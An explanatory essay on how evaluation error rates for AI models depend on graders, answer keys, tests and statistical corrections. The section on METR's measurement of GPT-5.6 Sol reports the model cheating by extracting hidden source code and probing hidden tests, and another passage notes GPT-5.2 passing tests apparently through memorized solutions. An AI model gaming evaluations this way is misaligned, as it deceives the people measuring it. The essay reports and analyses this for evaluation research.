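*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a more recent comparison, suggests that models can replace human graders for some errors but not others. It gave six models the same definitions and examples that human graders had used to find defects in 322 documents. On an agreement measure with a maximum of 1, the human graders scored 0.92 with one another, and the best model scored 0.57 with them. The human graders recorded misuse of a real programming function in 40.4% of the documents, and no model did so in more than 28.6%. The models came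 closer to the human graders on invented functions and false facts. The researchers kept the human labels.

Human labels can also be wrong, even when people have checked them. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) re-examined 100 human annotations of papers about datasets with the help of GPT-4.1 mini's output. It found that 26% were incorrect despite having passed quality control, mostly because people had overlooked details. If a model grader disagrees with such labels, the model may be right. Researchers need a reference judgement on the disputed cases to find out, and on some of the agreed ones, because people and models can make the same mistake.

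Developers can also divide the grading between people and models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes fact-checking in which people handled the sentences that a model was less confident about. The model was significantly less accurate than people on these sentences, so letting it check them instead would have produced more errors. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends that experts decide which facts a good answer needs and that a model look for those facts in large numbers of answers. Experts then don't have to reread similar answers or react to a machine's verdict. A list of required facts makes omissions easy to record, but it won't reveal false statements about anything the experts left off the list.

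## Errors that come from answer keys, tests and scoring rules

In many evaluations, a program grades the answers by comparing them with an answer key or running the model's code against a set of tests. Tone and layout don't affect the result, but a correct answer can be counted as an error if the key or tests are faulty. Such faults often raise the false-alarm rate, whereas confident wording mostly leads human graders to miss errors.

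### Labels that people got wrong

Many answer keys consist of labels that people assigned to each item when they built a dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) rechecked such labels in four collections of paired texts, where each label records whether the second text is consistent with the first. In one item, the first text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016 and the second is "She is the nominee in 2016", yet the label was "inconsistent".

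The team tested four models, including GPT-4 and PaLM2, on 160 items from each collection, using four differently worded prompts, and averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each label. When the average favoured the opposite label, two of the researchers independently judged the item again, without seeing the original label or the models' prediction, and then tried to resolve their disagreements.

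The models disputed 182 of the 640 labels, and the researchers found 84 of those 182 wrong. So the models were mistaken in slightly more than half of the disputes, but they were right more than two-thirds of the time when their average confidence exceeded 95%. The share of wrong labels ranged from 6.2% for paraphrases to 21.2% for dialogue.

Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models against both sets of labels. The table shows six of them, ranked by AUC. The last two are smaller models that the team trained on other items from the same collections.

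| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 83% | 3 → 1 |
| PaLM2 | 71% | 81% | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 83% | 4 → 4 |
| Llama 3 | 52% | 55% | 7 → 6 |
| DeBERTa-v3, with earlier training on a similar task | 87% | 87% | 1 → 2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 76% | 73% | 2 → 8 |

Because there are only two possible labels, these changes show roughly how often each model had agreed with a wrong one. GPT-4 had disagreed with about 74 of the 84 wrong labels, and each time its correct answer was marked wrong. These correct answers made up more than two-fifths of its recorded errors. DeBERTa-v3 had agreed with about 52 of the wrong labels, perhaps because it was trained on similar labels, so its score fell when they were corrected.

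The corrected scores probably overstate the large models' accuracy somewhat. The researchers changed a label only if the four models' answers had differed from it, so every correction moved the key towards the models' answers. Where a label and the models were wrong in the same way, the label stayed and the models' answers were still marked correct. GPT-4o, which was not used to select the suspect labels, gained almost as much as GPT-4, but similar models may make similar mistakes.

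The people who wrote the labels may have taken shortcuts. Nahum and colleagues list fatigue, inattention, poor guidelines and the subjectivity of the task as possible causes of wrong labels. In their trial, crowdworkers with minimal qualifications agreed with one another barely more than by chance. But the original labellers never saw the nine models' answers, so the style of those answers can't have influenced the labels.

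Shortcuts are a more likely cause when the label is a preference, because the labeller has read two answers and picked one. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of such choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the human labels wrong. At least two of three model judges agreed on 118 of these, and all three agreed on only 38. Three other models disagreed with the human label in 73% to 83% of the confirmed cases, and lost a point each time. However, the judgements that these labels were wrong came from models, which may share preferences that the labellers did not have.

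### Keys without a human reader

Programs also write answer keys, and they can introduce errors that don't come from a reader's shortcuts. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, a 2025 audit, examined medical calculations whose answer key came from GPT-4 and computer code. GPT-4 extracted values from patient notes and in one case seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, which gave a physiologically impossible figure. The code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one value twice. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed.

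Another question in the set had no valid answer, because it called for a correction meant for high blood sugar when the patient's was low. The audit recommends keeping such questions and changing the key to "N/A", so that a model gets credit for declining to calculate.

Wrong labels can also spread because developers rarely revisit labels after release and often copy them into new benchmarks, as Land (2026) points out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Land flagged suspicious questions using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the properties of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The method can also identify models that agree with wrong labels unusually often, possibly because they saw the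 test in training.

Even with a correct key, a program can mark right answers wrong if it matches them to the key too strictly. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked models about nested sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Their program checked each answer for the exact words of the key, then for other forms of those words and, for most questions, then for a similar meaning. It marked "cross-examined" wrong as an answer to "What did the doctor do?" because the key was "cross-examine the lawyer". The researchers checked the program's verdicts on half of the dataset by hand and found that 1.05% were mistaken, mostly because the matching was too strict.

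The Aveiro graders also marked down brief correct answers, but because they wanted more information, whereas this program only measured the distance between two strings of words. Madhusudan and colleagues treated "cross-examined" as correct, but someone who wanted complete answers could reasonably have disagreed, so this correction was partly a choice of scoring rule.

### Correct code that fails the tests

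SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems from 12 real Python projects. Each problem starts with a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the developers' fix, but not the tests. Its fix counts as correct only if it passes the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, as well as older tests that check whether everything else still works.

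*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring one particular way of writing the solution. In 26, they were too wide, covering functions that the problem description did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

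One of the narrow tests is for a problem about pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user reported that it ignored type hints, which Python programmers use to declare what kind of value a variable holds. For a class with the parameter `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to include `a : String`.

Suppose a model changes the tool so that it draws exactly this. The original developers did this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name. That name isn't in the user's report. If the model put its code in an existing function or gave a new one a different name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any tests. The evaluation then records a failure, although the diagram is right.

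In one problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests check more than the description covers. The description covers one bug, in which a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic misses the solution *x* = 0. The developers had fixed two other bugs in the function at the same time, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

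OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it audited, or 59.4%. That rate doesn't apply to the whole set of 500, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty. Models rarely solve a problem whose tests fail correct solutions, so such problems accumulate among the unsolved ones. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole set. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can't often fail correct solutions.

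Automated tests can pass wrong solutions as well as reject correct ones. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites UTBoost, a project that added tests to SWE-bench problems and exposed incorrect solutions that had counted as correct.

Even 16.4% is a lot when the best models are close to the maximum. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the maximum would be 83.6%, and the highest score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But some models did pass problems of this kind, apparently because they had memorized the original solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning mentioned when the developers had introduced it. A model that had worked out its own solution would probably have failed. OpenAI stopped reporting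 scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks came from real software projects, which left some too strict, too vague or misleading. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing suspect problems changed the order of models on public leaderboards.

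A program runs these tests, so a human reader's shortcuts can't affect the result. People did review the problems beforehand. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had three engineers examine each of 1,699 candidate problems. The reviewers approved all 82 problems that the later audit found faulty. They may have read too quickly, but it is also hard to foresee every correct solution that a test might wrongly reject.

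### The FrontierMath corrections

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the answer scores one point or none.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the new version of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These 147 problems are 42% of the whole original set of 350, whereas the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified is a share of only part of its set.

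Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". All the models' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed similar. The formula for the recorded error rate helps explain this. Suppose that a share *k* of the keys is wrong, that a correct answer always fails against a wrong key, and that wrong answers never match any key. The catch rate is then 1 and the false-alarm rate is *k*, so

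r = e + (1 − e)·k

With *k* at 0.42, a model that gets 10% of the problems wrong would have a recorded error rate of about 48%, and one that gets 30% wrong would have a rate of about 59%. Both models look much worse than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to about 12, but the better model stays ahead. The real effect was probably smaller, because some of the 147 errors may not have changed the answer. The ranking in Nahum's study moved more because only some models shared the mistakes in the labels.

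An answer's plausibility could not affect the scoring program, but it may have influenced the people who vetted the problems. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, another set of very hard questions, sorts defects by whether they occur in the question, the answer or the worked solution. One of its categories covers official solutions that look correct but contain a subtle error. A vetter could approve such a solution because it looks right, just as a grader accepts a plausible answer from a model. It is not known whether this happened with FrontierMath.

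### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Epoch AI could correct its answer keys because the right answer to a mathematics problem can be established, but correcting a key can't settle how to score a model that cheats. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, faced that question in June when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time.

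METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
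|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

In an invented example, a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, cheats successfully four times and fails three times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and the task lies beyond its time horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the task lies within the horizon. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives three successes in six, or 50%, which puts the task exactly at the horizon.

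The differences are so large partly because the tasks are too short. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the figures of 71 and 270 hours are extrapolations. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the tests by any means, which is useful for judging the tests but overstates its skill at the tasks. Leaving out attempts where the model cheated makes sense only if it would have done about as well on them as on the rest, and it may well have cheated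 most where it was struggling.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

Applying any rule except the one that counts cheating as success requires somebody or something to detect the cheating, although choosing the rule does not involve a reader's shortcut. Undetected cheating counts as an honest success, a mistake that a closer check could correct. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the same model could get a different time horizon under the same rule.

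## Whether a measured error belongs to the model or to the evaluation

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours for the same attempts, depending on how METR counted cheating. Recorded error rates also depend on how people grade. Oliveira and colleagues go further, concluding from their Aveiro study that a plausible answer and a reader's shortcuts "co-construct" error itself.

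Saying that a measured error belongs to both the model and the evaluation could mean that the model and the graders together determine the recorded error rate, which the evidence strongly supports. It could also mean that some defects, such as irrelevance or lack of clarity, exist only in relation to a reader, which is partly right. Or it could mean that the model and the reader jointly make even factual errors, which is wrong.

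### The recorded rate as a joint product

The recorded error rate is *r* = *e·s* + (1 − *e*)·*f*, where *e* is the actual error rate, *s* is the share of errors that graders catch, and *f* is the share of correct outputs they mark as errors. If graders miss some errors and raise some false alarms, and how often they do so varies with the grading, *r* can change while *e* stays the same. Freitag's team showed this directly by having professionals and crowdworkers grade the same translations, with different results.

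The catch rate *s* depends on the model as well as the graders. Hosking's crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the factual errors in assertive answers, but perhaps as many as 57% in cautious ones. A developer therefore can't measure a grader's catch rate once and treat it as fixed.

However, this doesn't mean the actual errors are a joint product too. A thermometer's reading depends on both the room and the thermometer, but the room has a temperature whether or not the thermometer is accurate. In the formula, replacing the graders does not change *e*.

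### Defects that depend on a reader

An explanation can be clear to a programmer and useless to someone who has never seen code, as with the Aveiro study's triangle calculation in Python. Clarity depends on the reader, so nobody can judge it without knowing who will read the text.

Relevance depends more on the request than on the reader. Airline rules are irrelevant to a question about a late bus, whoever reads the answer. The reader matters more when the request is vague, as when the teacher in the Aveiro study asked about regulations without naming a country and the chatbots had to guess which one.

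A grader can be wrong about a defect even when the defect depends on the reader. If a developer wants an explanation for twelve-year-olds, researchers can test whether twelve-year-olds understand it, and the test may show that an adult grader was wrong to call it clear or unclear. Satisfaction, which the Aveiro team also asked about, is different, because a grader who says that an answer left them dissatisfied can hardly be mistaken about that.

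### Factual errors and the invented charter

Oliveira and colleagues also attribute errors to probabilities and expectations, and deny that errors are "a deviation from a ground truth." They argue that language models predict likely text rather than verify facts, and that readers trust fluent text and fill in its gaps. They conclude that the model and the reader produce errors jointly.

The premise about models explains how false statements arise, but how a statement arises doesn't determine whether it is true. If a clerk guesses a company's telephone number and it reaches somebody else, the number is wrong, even though it was a guess. The premise about readers explains why a false statement goes unnoticed, but a reader who misses an error has not helped to make it.

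The invented UNESCO charter shows that an answer can contain a factual error without a reader taking a shortcut. LeChat's account of the charter was false before anyone read it, all three graders rejected the answer, and Oliveira and colleagues themselves treat it as false.

The analysts also relied on the fact that the charter does not exist when they criticised the graders for accepting Gemini's list of changes. Their diagnosis of automation bias also requires the answer to be wrong whether or not people trust it. The study was meant to find which errors people miss, which assumes that the errors exist even when nobody notices them.

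Oliveira and colleagues could reply that they mean failure, which their abstract defines as "a relational breakdown" between the model's plausibility and human judgement. On this definition, an answer might fail when it misinforms its reader. That takes both a false statement and a reader who believes it, so the graders who rejected LeChat's answer prevented a failure even though the answer contained an error.

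This version of the claim is defensible and measurable. In the invented example of models A and B, the grader accepted 200 of model B's faulty answers and rejected 30 of its sound ones. If both kinds of misjudgement count as breakdowns, model B has 230 per 1,000 answers and model A has 130. Better graders would reduce both numbers without any change to the models.

But the reply does not show that the model and the evaluation jointly produce factual errors. A reader is misinformed only if they believe something false, so defining failure as misinforming the reader already assumes that there is a fact the answer can get wrong.

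### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a related problem they call epistemia, in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim, so people feel they know something without having judged it.

Their accounts differ on where the fault lies. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi calls epistemia "a flaw in people's interpretation" of the models, in which people treat plausibility as a substitute for truth. The academic paper attributes it to the models' architecture, which lacks any mechanism for forming and revising beliefs, and says it is "not a psychological quirk". It adds that epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate.

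If epistemia is a flaw in interpretation, it resembles a low catch rate, in that the model produces a false claim and the reader mistakenly accepts it. If it is a feature of the architecture, it has little to do with error rates. Someone who accepts a correct answer without checking it is then also in a state of epistemia, but a grader would have no error to record. Researchers would have to observe whether people check answers to find out how common this is, because even a perfect measurement of *e* would not show it.

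The evidence about the models is also weaker than the wording suggests. Quattrociocchi's team asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to the people's, but their justifications reflected patterns of language, while people referred to facts and earlier events. Such justifications are poor evidence of how a person or model reached a judgement, as Nisbett and Wilson found with students and Marioriyad's team found with model graders.

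Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that models have no internal signal of their own uncertainty. But in Steyvers's experiments, the models' answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. This may not count as self-monitoring, but the probabilities do carry information about likely errors.

### Judging the whole practice

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, share the worry about plausible text but object to the comparison behind it. Quattrociocchi's team compares a person with instruments, colleagues and institutions to a model with none of these. Cabitza and Colombo argue for evaluating the complete practice in which people prompt a model, interpret its answer, verify it and use it.

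They illustrate this with two doctors who use the same model. One consults only the model. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, and shows where sources conflict. This doctor must verify and countersign each statement before it enters the medical record. The second arrangement may be much more reliable although the model is the same, partly because the doctor is more likely to catch errors.

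This relational view is stronger than the claim that readers help to make factual errors. Cabitza and Colombo still treat an invented fact or source as false. In their view, whether people can trace a claim to its evidence and contest it depends on the practice. They add that a correct statement can also be defective, for example if it presents a disputed interpretation as settled.

A hospital choosing a system should test the whole practice, because that is what will affect patients. A developer who wants to improve the system needs separate figures for the model and the grader. With model B, 20 of every 100 answers are faulty and get past the grader. The developer could reduce this to 10 by lowering the model's error rate from 40% to 20% or by raising the grader's catch rate from 50% to 75%, but only the first change would make the model more accurate.

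### Graders as measuring instruments

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as ideology or media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend using social scientists' approach to measurement for AI systems. Researchers first narrow a broad concept to an explicit definition. They then build instruments, such as grader guidelines, scoring rules and computer programs, and use them to measure what they have defined.

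The approach separates disputes about the definition from disputes about the instrument. The Aveiro graders who faulted LeChat's short answer about AI in schools may have disagreed with the analysts about how complete an answer has to be. Rechecking the answer would not resolve that dispute, which is about the definition. The missed telephone number is a failure of the instrument, since presumably everyone would agree that a wrong number is an error.

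This view can include defects that depend on the reader, as long as the definition specifies which reader. It doesn't assume that every concept has a set of correct labels. Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no universally agreed labels, so researchers need several kinds of evidence that an instrument measures what they intend. They might test whether its results match those of other instruments or predict something else that the concept should predict.

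Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply methods from educational testing to the graders themselves. They used existing scores that 15 trained people had given to summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers, and the graders scored each on four criteria from 1 to 7. The statistical model describes the odds that a grader gives a score of *k* instead of the next lower score:

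log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the summary, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the grader's severity, and τ_k describes how readily this grader moves up to score *k*. If one grader is a unit more severe than another but otherwise identical, the severe grader's odds of giving the same summary the higher score are about 2.7 times lower. With enough overlap in the summaries that graders score, the model can estimate severity and quality together.

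Some graders were consistently lenient and others severe. The ranking of the summarisers changed when Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish replaced raw averages with a model that ignored severity. It changed more drastically when the model accounted for severity. The researchers had to fit the model separately for each summariser, which makes the comparison less certain.

Adjusting for severity solves only part of the problem, because it measures each grader relative to the others. If all 15 had overlooked the same false statements, none of them would look lenient.

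### One recorded rate, two different models

Graders' marks alone can't reveal the actual error rate, however many marks there are. Starting from *r* = *f* + *e*(*s* − *f*), subtracting *f* and dividing by *s* − *f* gives the actual rate:

e = (r − f) / (s − f)

This requires *s* and *f* to differ. If they were equal, graders would mark faulty and sound answers equally often, and their marks would not help tell the two apart. With usable graders, *s* is larger than *f*.

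The difficulty is that a grading study without a reference judgement supplies only *r*. Model B's recorded rate was 0.23, and two very different models could have produced it:

| | Persuasive model | Accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error rate (*e*) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Catch rate (*s*) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| False-alarm rate (*f*) | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Recorded from faulty answers (*e·s*) | 0.200 | 0.182 |
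| Recorded from sound answers ((1 − *e*)·*f*) | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| Recorded error rate (*r*) | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Statisticians say that *e* is not identifiable here, because different values of it fit the data equally well. Grading a million more answers would make *r* more precise but would not help choose between the two columns. Knowing roughly how accurate the graders are narrows the range only somewhat. If they catch at least half of the errors and wrongly mark at most a tenth of the sound answers, a recorded error rate of 23% could reflect an actual rate anywhere from about 14% to 46%.

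*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model grader reported no errors where human review confirmed 23 defects. When *r* is zero, the formula can't return an actual rate above zero, however many errors the grader missed. A report of zero errors could therefore mean that the system made none or that the grader missed them all.

### How agreement can hide errors

With several graders, it seems possible to estimate each one's accuracy without a reference judgement. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979, and researchers now also apply it to model graders. The method estimates a separate catch rate and false-alarm rate for each grader. It can start by treating the majority verdict on every answer as correct and calculating each grader's rates on that basis. It then uses these rates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be faulty, giving more weight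 to the graders who seem more reliable. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Three graders are just enough for this. Their marks on an answer can form eight patterns, from all three marking it to none. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 1, so only seven are independent. That matches the number of unknowns, which are the actual error rate and two rates for each grader. If the graders do better than guessing, one can generally solve for all seven.

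But the solution assumes that graders err independently. Among faulty answers, if one grader misses an error, another must be no more likely to miss it, and the same applies to false alarms among correct answers. If three graders each miss half of the errors independently, 12.5% of the errors (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) get past all three. If all three rely on the same cue, such as a confident tone, they may miss the same half.

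The table shows both cases for 1,000 answers, of which 400 are faulty. To keep the arithmetic simple, the graders raise no false alarms.

| Faulty answers | Independent graders | Graders who follow one cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by all three | 50 | 200 |
| Marked by exactly two | 150 | 0 |
| Marked by exactly one | 150 | 0 |
| Marked by none | 50 | 200 |

In both cases, each grader marks 200 answers. When the graders are independent, the second marks 100 of the 200 answers that the first marked, which suggests that the second grader catches half of the errors. If the 200 answers that grader marked are half of the total, there are 400 faulty answers, which is the correct number.

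Graders who all follow the same cue mark the same 200 answers. By the same reasoning, each grader appears to catch every error, and the estimate is 200 faulty answers instead of 400. The Dawid-Skene method would treat their perfect agreement as perfect accuracy.

Graders who work separately still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that the Dawid-Skene method has no term for the difficulty of individual items, and compares it with a method that does.

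Shared mistakes are common among model graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the verdicts of nine models on about 1,000 items with reference labels. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be worth as much:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were marked wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models shared a tendency to find contradictions that the reference labels did not record. Some of the 51 labels may have been wrong, as Nahum's team found for many labels that models disagreed with. Agreement among the nine models therefore does not show whether they share a mistake or the label is wrong.

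Researchers can account for dependence between graders when combining their labels. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three graders, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. In it, a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when given each grader's exact error rates, because it counts the two similar graders as separate evidence. *JABER* (2026) describes a method that, as new judgements arrive, continues to allow that graders may agree because the label is right or because they share a bias.

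In the extreme example, however, reanalyzing the marks cannot help, because perfect graders who saw 200 faulty answers would produce the same marks as graders with a shared blind spot who saw 400: three marks on each of 200 answers and none on the other 800. Somebody has to check some of the unmarked answers more carefully. If the graders share a blind spot, a quarter of the 800 are faulty, so a careful check of a random 20 would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one faulty answer.

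### What reference judgements add

Researchers can estimate *s* and *f* from a small set of reference judgements on answers that the ordinary graders have also judged. They then put both estimates into the formula for *e* to get the corrected rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model graders, with a margin of error that accounts for both sets of judgements.

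Suppose researchers check 250 random answers from the model with a recorded rate of 0.23. They would find about 100 faulty answers if it is the persuasive model and about 50 if it is the accurate one, so they could easily tell the two apart. The share of faulty answers in the sample also estimates *e* directly, without using the ordinary grades.

Whether the correction improves on that simple estimate depends on how good the ordinary graders are. If they have graded so many answers that *r* is practically exact, the approximate 95% margin for the corrected rate is

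1.96 × √(e²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − e)²·f(1 − f)/m₀) / (s − f)

where *m₁* is the number of faulty answers in the reference set and *m₀* the number of sound ones. The table compares the methods for a reference set of 250.

| Method | Persuasive model | Accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference judgements alone | ±6 points | ±5 points |
| Corrected recorded rate | ±10 points | ±4 points |
| Combination of both | ±5 points | ±3 points |

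For the persuasive model, the corrected error rate is less precise than a rate estimated from the reference judgements alone. The graders catch only half of the errors, and dividing by the small difference between *s* and *f* magnifies every uncertainty. A developer with such graders would do better to ignore their marks than to correct them this way. For the accurate model, the graders are good enough that correcting their marks helps.

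The last row uses the version of prediction-powered inference that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with the Rogan-Gladen correction. It starts with the error rate in the reference set and adjusts it for how typical that set is. If graders marked 20% of the answers in the set as faulty but 23% of all answers, the set probably contains slightly too few faulty answers, so the method raises the estimate. A weight reduces the adjustment when the grades are unreliable.

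More ordinary grades cannot make up for too few reference judgements. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point for model graders, which can produce grades in almost unlimited numbers. It also warns against choosing graders by overall accuracy. If 95% of the answers are correct, a grader that accepts every answer is 95% accurate but catches no errors.

Corrections based on small reference sets can give impossible or inconclusive results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, one set contained only three examples of a recommended item that was missing from the catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates for that set fell below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 reference judgements for each of two conditions. After correction, the difference between the conditions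 could lie between about −15 and +20 points, which was too wide a range to show which was better.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

Measuring the graders' catch rate and false-alarm rate once and reusing them for every model reduces the number of expensive reference judgements needed. This is valid if both rates are the same for all the models, even if some models make more errors than others. But a confident tone changes how graders respond, so the rates may differ most among the models a developer wants to compare.

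Take models A and B again, with recorded rates of 0.31 and 0.23. Suppose that a developer measures the graders on model A's answers, correctly finds *s* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.10, and uses these figures for both models:

Model A: (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30

Model B: (0.23 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 0.19

Model A's estimate is right, but Model B's is less than half its actual rate of 0.40, and Model B's apparent lead has grown from 8 points to 11. The correction has made a misleading comparison look more rigorous. To avoid this, the developer needs reference judgements on answers from both models.

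Published studies still sometimes have to apply error rates measured on one kind of data to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different peer reviews were similar. The team measured its accuracy on 164 pairs and applied the resulting correction to a set of 65,704. None of the 164 pairs consisted of two points written by people, and the team calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested". A larger reference set of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not test that assumption.

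### When the experts disagree

These corrections treat the reference judgement as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that humans agree or that a fixed procedure has resolved any disagreement. When experts disagree, researchers first need to know why.

An expert may have overlooked something. A second look, a source or a test run can then correct the judgement, which can serve as the reference. This works for errors such as wrong telephone numbers and invented charters. If two experts rely on the same surface cue, they may overlook the same error, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that the reference is correct. Errors planted by researchers avoid this problem, though they may be easier or harder to find than a model's own.

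In other cases the criteria are ambiguous, or competent people have good reasons to apply different standards. Evaluators usually merge several human ratings into one "gold" label, but *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that many such items may have no single correct label. In its experiments, the usual way of validating model graders sometimes selected a grader that performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by another method.

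Disagreement between expert graders limits how precisely an error rate can describe a model. Suppose two experts check 250 answers and agree that 80 are faulty and 140 are sound, but disagree about the other 30. The error rate is 32% if none of the disputed answers counts as faulty and 44% if all of them do. Checking more answers would not narrow this range if the experts kept disagreeing about the same share.

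A more specific definition of error can narrow the disagreement between graders. If the Aveiro form for round 3 had included separate boxes for false statements and missing information, graders who found LeChat's answer on AI in schools incomplete could have said so without recording a factual error. Where experts still apply different standards, researchers can report an error rate for each standard.
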